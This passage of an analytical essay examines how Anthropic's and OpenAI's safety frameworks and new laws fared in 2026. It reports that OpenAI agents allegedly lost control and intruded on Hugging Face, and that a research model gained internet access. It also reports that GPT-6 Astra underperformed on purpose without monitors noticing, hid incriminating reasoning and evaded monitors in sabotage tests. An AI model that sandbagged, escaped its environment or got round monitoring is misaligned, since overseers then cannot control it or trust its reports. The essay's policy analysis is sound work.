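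The EU can impose larger penalties. Signatories of its Code of Practice agree to implement their frameworks, record how and why they change them, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

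If the company in the example had $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million. A 30 percent chance of paying it would add $90 million to the expected penalty, for a total of $135 million. The company would then wait even after the rival's release. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the fine would be for breaching the Act, which is less specific than many company promises.

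The US government began reviewing leading models in 2026 but has published no measure of harm to judge them by. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Developers therefore can't plan for a known threshold, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

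### The first alleged breaches

Within weeks of California's law taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following the company's own framework (Fortune, February 2026). OpenAI treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. The dispute concerned safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's intentions. In the framework's main table, OpenAI requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model with High cyber abilities, but the risk description beside that requirement refers to cyber abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI argued that the safeguards apply only when a model has both.

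Both readings are possible, which is a problem for the law as well as for OpenAI. A duty to follow one's own framework gives a company a reason to write ambiguously, because an unclear promise is harder to break. In contract cases, courts usually read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. They could do something similar here, though nothing in SB 53 requires them to.

The second accusation involves less interpretation. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess new models for four kinds of risk and assign them to tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company published no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts these as at least three violations. OpenAI replied that it was confident it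 had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, the danger that had just become most prominent.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 also requires a developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. If the Midas Project is right about all three releases, the maximum fine would be $3 million, counting one violation per release. The law caps the fine per violation but doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the maximum would be higher if a court counted each missing assessment separately.

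California's lawsuit over the intrusion at Hugging Face relies on older laws instead of SB 53. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the court accepts this argument, a company could be liable for breaking a published safety promise even where no AI law applies, which would also give companies a reason to promise less.

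The state seeks $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted the more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of agents, the combined penalty would be about $400,000. If it counted a million customers who had each read a misleading assurance, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and asks for binding orders to stop them. An order could matter more than the penalties or the surrendered profits, because a court can keep enforcing it whatever OpenAI's competitors do.

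Proving that a company broke a promise is difficult even for a state with subpoena powers. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered a subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is only the state's claim, and companies often dispute how much a subpoena requires. But if it is accurate, an ordinary customer has very little chance of discovering a broken promise.

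*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, proposed extending it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request fits the payoff example, because a duty that binds every large developer puts a cautious one at less of a disadvantage. The duty would also cover the kind of incident OpenAI had already had to deal with, so it might burden OpenAI less than other developers.

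Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could decide whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, instead of leaving that judgment to the company that wants to use an escape clause. Its decisions would bind the three companies only if leaving the body were worse for them than obeying it.

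## Two commitments tested in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a promise that was about to become difficult to keep. Anthropic rewrote its promise in February, before it had found that any model had reached the relevant threshold. OpenAI's promise was still in force in August, when the company concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

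### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic opened version 2.2 of its policy with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause whenever the safeguards fell behind, despite an escape clause in a footnote. Anthropic removed that commitment from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund compare the old and new texts.

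| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Implied promise to pause | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Future safeguards | Levels set out two steps ahead | Plans for the next step only |
| Protection against theft by states | Promised for more capable models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI research threshold | One for replacing an entry-level researcher, another for dramatic acceleration | One, for compressing two years of progress into one |
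| Duty when AI can replace an entry-level researcher | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | None |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | In force | Kept, whatever competitors do |

Some of these losses are smaller than they look. Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it reserved for later models, so outsiders would have struggled to hold the company to them. It also did not lower any existing protection.

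The timing of the change to the research threshold is more awkward. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two old thresholds. It added that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached it, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold. If it had stayed in place, Anthropic would probably have had to write the safety case for one of its next models. In its defence, Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 on the day of the February announcement. It was therefore still doing much of the analysis, but it no longer had to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

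Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it had removed. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In the report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it considers a model dangerous, it must say so, even when competitors' models make its own contribution to the danger small. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated safety goals. It calls these "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", and says they are not hard commitments.

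Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead, for as long as its lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their level of protection.

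Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak, or if Anthropic can't tell how good they are. This is probably the most likely situation, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. That wording only describes an attitude, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

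### The argument for not pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the others carry on, the pause removes only that company's share. The company also falls behind, so it can no longer do safety research on the most capable models and has less influence on everyone else. The least careful developers then set the pace, and the world may be less safe than if the careful one had continued. Semafor cites an Anthropic executive's remark to *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

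The argument works only for a company whose models add less risk than its influence removes, and a company's own staff are poorly placed to judge that. Suppose a careful developer's models carry a 0.2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, and its rivals' models carry a combined 3 percent. If the careful developer paused, its rivals would lose the benefit of its research and example, and their risk would rise to 3.3 percent. Pausing would remove 0.2 points of risk and add 0.3, so continuing would be slightly safer. But if the developer's own models carried a 1 percent risk, pausing would be much safer.

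A pause might also change what the rivals do. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to deal with the collective problem. In the example, a 10 percent chance that a pause leads to rules that halve the rivals' risk lowers the expected risk by about 0.17 points, which is enough to make pausing the better choice again. Nobody knows the real figures, so the argument is plausible but not decisive.

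Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, after arguing for if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment primer of 2024. He accepts that the move away from an implied promise to pause is the biggest change. He defends it by arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily think the company was binding itself. He also points to how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, and argues that the strongest security standards, meant to stop the best-resourced states, cannot currently be met. He does not expect sufficient regulation soon.

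His best point is about security. A promise to pause until a company has security that nobody can build is a promise to pause indefinitely, and Anthropic may not have understood this in 2023. He is also right about the old escape clause, but readers who misunderstood the old promise therefore have reason to be sceptical of the new ones.

### GovAI's verdict and the strongest criticism

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came round to it after a closer reading. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They still expect the change to raise the chance that Anthropic deploys a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry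 that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding reports like Anthropic's.

Anthropic could also have kept the promise to pause and agreed to let an independent body, once one existed, decide when the escape clause applied. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing or spending for the safety goals, or board approval before the company deploys models above a certain level of ability.

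They also argue that a company that believes in the collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for legislation, including a government power to block risky training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The harshest criticism came from Mowshowitz, who wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new text leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but it also decides what counts as a good argument. Mowshowitz accepts that a company can't know all its red lines in advance, but thinks it's a bad sign if the company can't state any.

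This criticism is mostly right about future models. Apart from the two situations that depend on competitors, the policy names no test result or level of risk at which Anthropic must hold a model back. The criticism is too harsh about current models, because the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons is firm, and outsiders can partly check it. But Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep that promise.

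### Whether Anthropic has kept the new promises

Anthropic published its first risk report in February and another in August, within the six-month limit. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its main argument about misaligned models in eight claims, one of which is that catastrophic harm from a model's known misalignment is likely to be mitigated. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

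In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its own models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It also disclosed two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model, one of which staff were already using heavily. Companies seldom volunteer this kind of information. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he admitted he had been wrong, provided that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst of it.

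METR reviewed the automated research section of both reports. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic did not think it had such a model on either occasion, so it apparently did more than Version 3.0 required. The reviews were critical. METR agreed with the February report's finding on automated research but concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

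The roadmap is easier to check because its goals had dates. Anthropic logs each change to the goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the earlier wording.

| Goal | First deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Plan for an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Deadline moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
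| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; goal retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

This is a fairly good record for seven months. The jailbreak result is the clearest success. Anthropic's automated system was tested on eight questions against each of three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons, for a total of 24 contests. It beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied the other. It took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the people. Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself, but it wrote down the test in February, before it had the result.

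Anthropic pushed back the deadline for the secure research environment by four and a half months, announcing the delay ten days before the plan was due. It said it had given the staff and money to a broader set of security improvements, which it thought would do more good. The final prototype also left out most of the physical security in the original description. Both decisions may have been sensible, but "broadly achieved" is a generous way to describe the result.

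The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, a public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company had promised to check a sample of its training data against the document. It did so, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and reasonably stopped doing it routinely. But Anthropic also admitted that it had not tested its arguments about alignment as extensively as it had intended, and it retired the goal 18 days after the deadline. The goal's status is listed as "retired", but "partly missed" would be more accurate.

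The main test of version 3.0 was Anthropic's November finding that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner traces the disclosure through three versions of the company's share prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. The 10 November version included the finding. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website or policy page. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so securities law may have done more than the safety policy to get the finding disclosed.

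Anthropic did not specify in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. In the system card for its newest public model, dated a day earlier, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's overall progress.

Under version 3.0, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a list of safety work but does not require it to stop anything. The list includes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for sabotage or theft. The roadmap's target for moving towards that state is 1 January 2027, 52 days after the finding. Anthropic had expected to reach the threshold in early 2027 at the soonest, and to have completed most of the roadmap's goals by then. The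 finding was based on expected progress, which gives some warning, so the monitoring may still be ready before the danger arises. But the policy does not require further acceleration to wait for the monitoring.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development if a model reached the Critical level, and could not resume until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic had removed a rule of this kind. The model Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rule.

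| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Between late July and 18 August | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level; paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause; kept its largest planned training run on hold; promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
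| 1 September | Announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its advanced cyber functions restricted |

OpenAI had strong evidence for the finding. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it target a well-defended browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In an operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account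 full control.

The Critical threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems, and these examples come from only a few. OpenAI could have argued that the model fell just short, so it deserves credit for classifying it as Critical. However, it announced the classification together with its judgement that the safeguards were good enough, when the label was no longer likely to delay the release by much. The label could have caused a longer delay in August, when OpenAI still said only that Astra might be Critical.

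OpenAI released Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access would get it first, and paying customers within days. Before the launch, Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reported a separate limit on the most advanced cybersecurity functions. A small group of testers got them first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

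### Did OpenAI halt as it had promised?

The two-week pause is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the Hugging Face intrusion in July seems a likelier cause than the threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as something it had already done. If the pause was over by then, it had started by 4 August at the latest, but OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the evening of 6 August. However, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

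What OpenAI did after the 7 August announcement is better evidence of the rule's effect. It stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls but continued other work on the model. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with software tools. Its earlier monitoring requirement had covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. On 18 August a significant number of projects were still on hold, but some training and testing of Astra was going ahead under the new controls.

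On the reading that favours OpenAI, this complied with the framework. The framework required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and the new security controls were those safeguards. Work could continue only if it met them. OpenAI also did not find that Astra had reached the threshold until about 1 September, by which time it had written the requirements and put them into practice. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

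On the stricter reading, OpenAI slowed Astra's development when it had committed to halt it. OpenAI had treated earlier models as High in biology when it could not rule out that they were, so by the same standard the duty to halt began on 7 August. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had defined the stronger security requirements "over the subsequent weeks" after the intrusion and was still implementing them. It was also still testing whether Astra's protections against misuse were adequate. If specifying adequate safeguards means finishing that work, some of Astra's development continued when it should have stopped.

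The stricter reading fits the wording better, at least for the first part of August, because a rule to halt development of a model is hard to reconcile with training parts of it. But the work that continued apparently had the strongest controls, and OpenAI gave priority to moving safety research into the new environments, so the more generous reading better fits the rule's purpose. Whether the company broke its promise depends on when it had "specified" the safeguards, and it has not published that date.

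Two days before the release, OpenAI published a description of the safeguards a Critical model needs. They must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to carry out whole attacks on such systems. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. These aims are sensible, but they include no pass mark. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters may have stopped some of the attempts that the models did not refuse. Without a figure fixed beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had required 91.5 percent or simply achieved it.

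One safeguard had also weakened. OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and it disclosed on release day that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks. OpenAI answered that Astra was better behaved overall and that these results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI had instructed it to evade monitoring. That is a reasonable answer about Astra's inclinations, but it is less reassuring about the monitors, which are meant to catch a model that turns out to have worse inclinations than expected.

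Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain the limits of its alignment tests more fully. It added that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. The correction was welcome, but customers were already using the model.

### The September pause and the missing framework

OpenAI stopped work again within three weeks of the release. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. No capability threshold was involved. This pause looks broader than the one in August, when OpenAI let some training continue under stricter controls. OpenAI may have acted more decisively this time because an escape from a closed environment is much easier to recognise than the moment when a model becomes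 able to attack "many" systems.

In September OpenAI also decided to withhold a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Critical label alone can't explain this, because the company had just released a model with that label. It held Astra back even though its published framework did not clearly require it to. Such a decision may protect people as well as a rule would, but customers and competitors can't predict it.

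OpenAI has apparently not yet published the revised framework. Constantin (2026) reported the plan on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's current safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review, with a written argument that the model is safe, before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

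These measures are more concrete than much of the 2025 framework, and some would probably have limited the July intrusion. But they describe how OpenAI works now, and a framework also has to state what ability or event will trigger the next halt and what would end it. OpenAI said in August that it needed a broader approach, but the 2025 text remains the public rule until the revision appears.

### The company's judgement and the rule

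Neither company let an outsider make the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about who was left to do the assessments. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the Astra finding. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

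OpenAI gave up more research time than Anthropic. It lost two weeks of some of its most important training and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic announced no comparable delay under version 3.0. It lost some trust but avoided the risk of a much longer pause later.

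The rule still made some difference at OpenAI. It gave the company a reason to tell the public within a day that Astra might be Critical, and the extra monitoring began on the day of that announcement. Without the framework, OpenAI might have done the same after the intrusion, but it would have been under less pressure to use such an alarming word about a model it wanted to sell. OpenAI used its own judgement to decide how long the halt would last, what work it would cover and what standard had to be met to end it.

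Anthropic made its judgement earlier, when it decided to stop promising a pause. Its November finding therefore led to reports and security work, but Anthropic remained free to decide whether to slow down. Under a policy like version 3.0, OpenAI could have made the same finding about Astra and released the model that day without breaking any promise to halt.

OpenAI's rule may also be weaker next time. It requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI can now say it has done so for cybersecurity. A later model's Critical cyber abilities would therefore not require a halt. The halt is still untested for AI self-improvement, where Anthropic has already reported meeting its own threshold.
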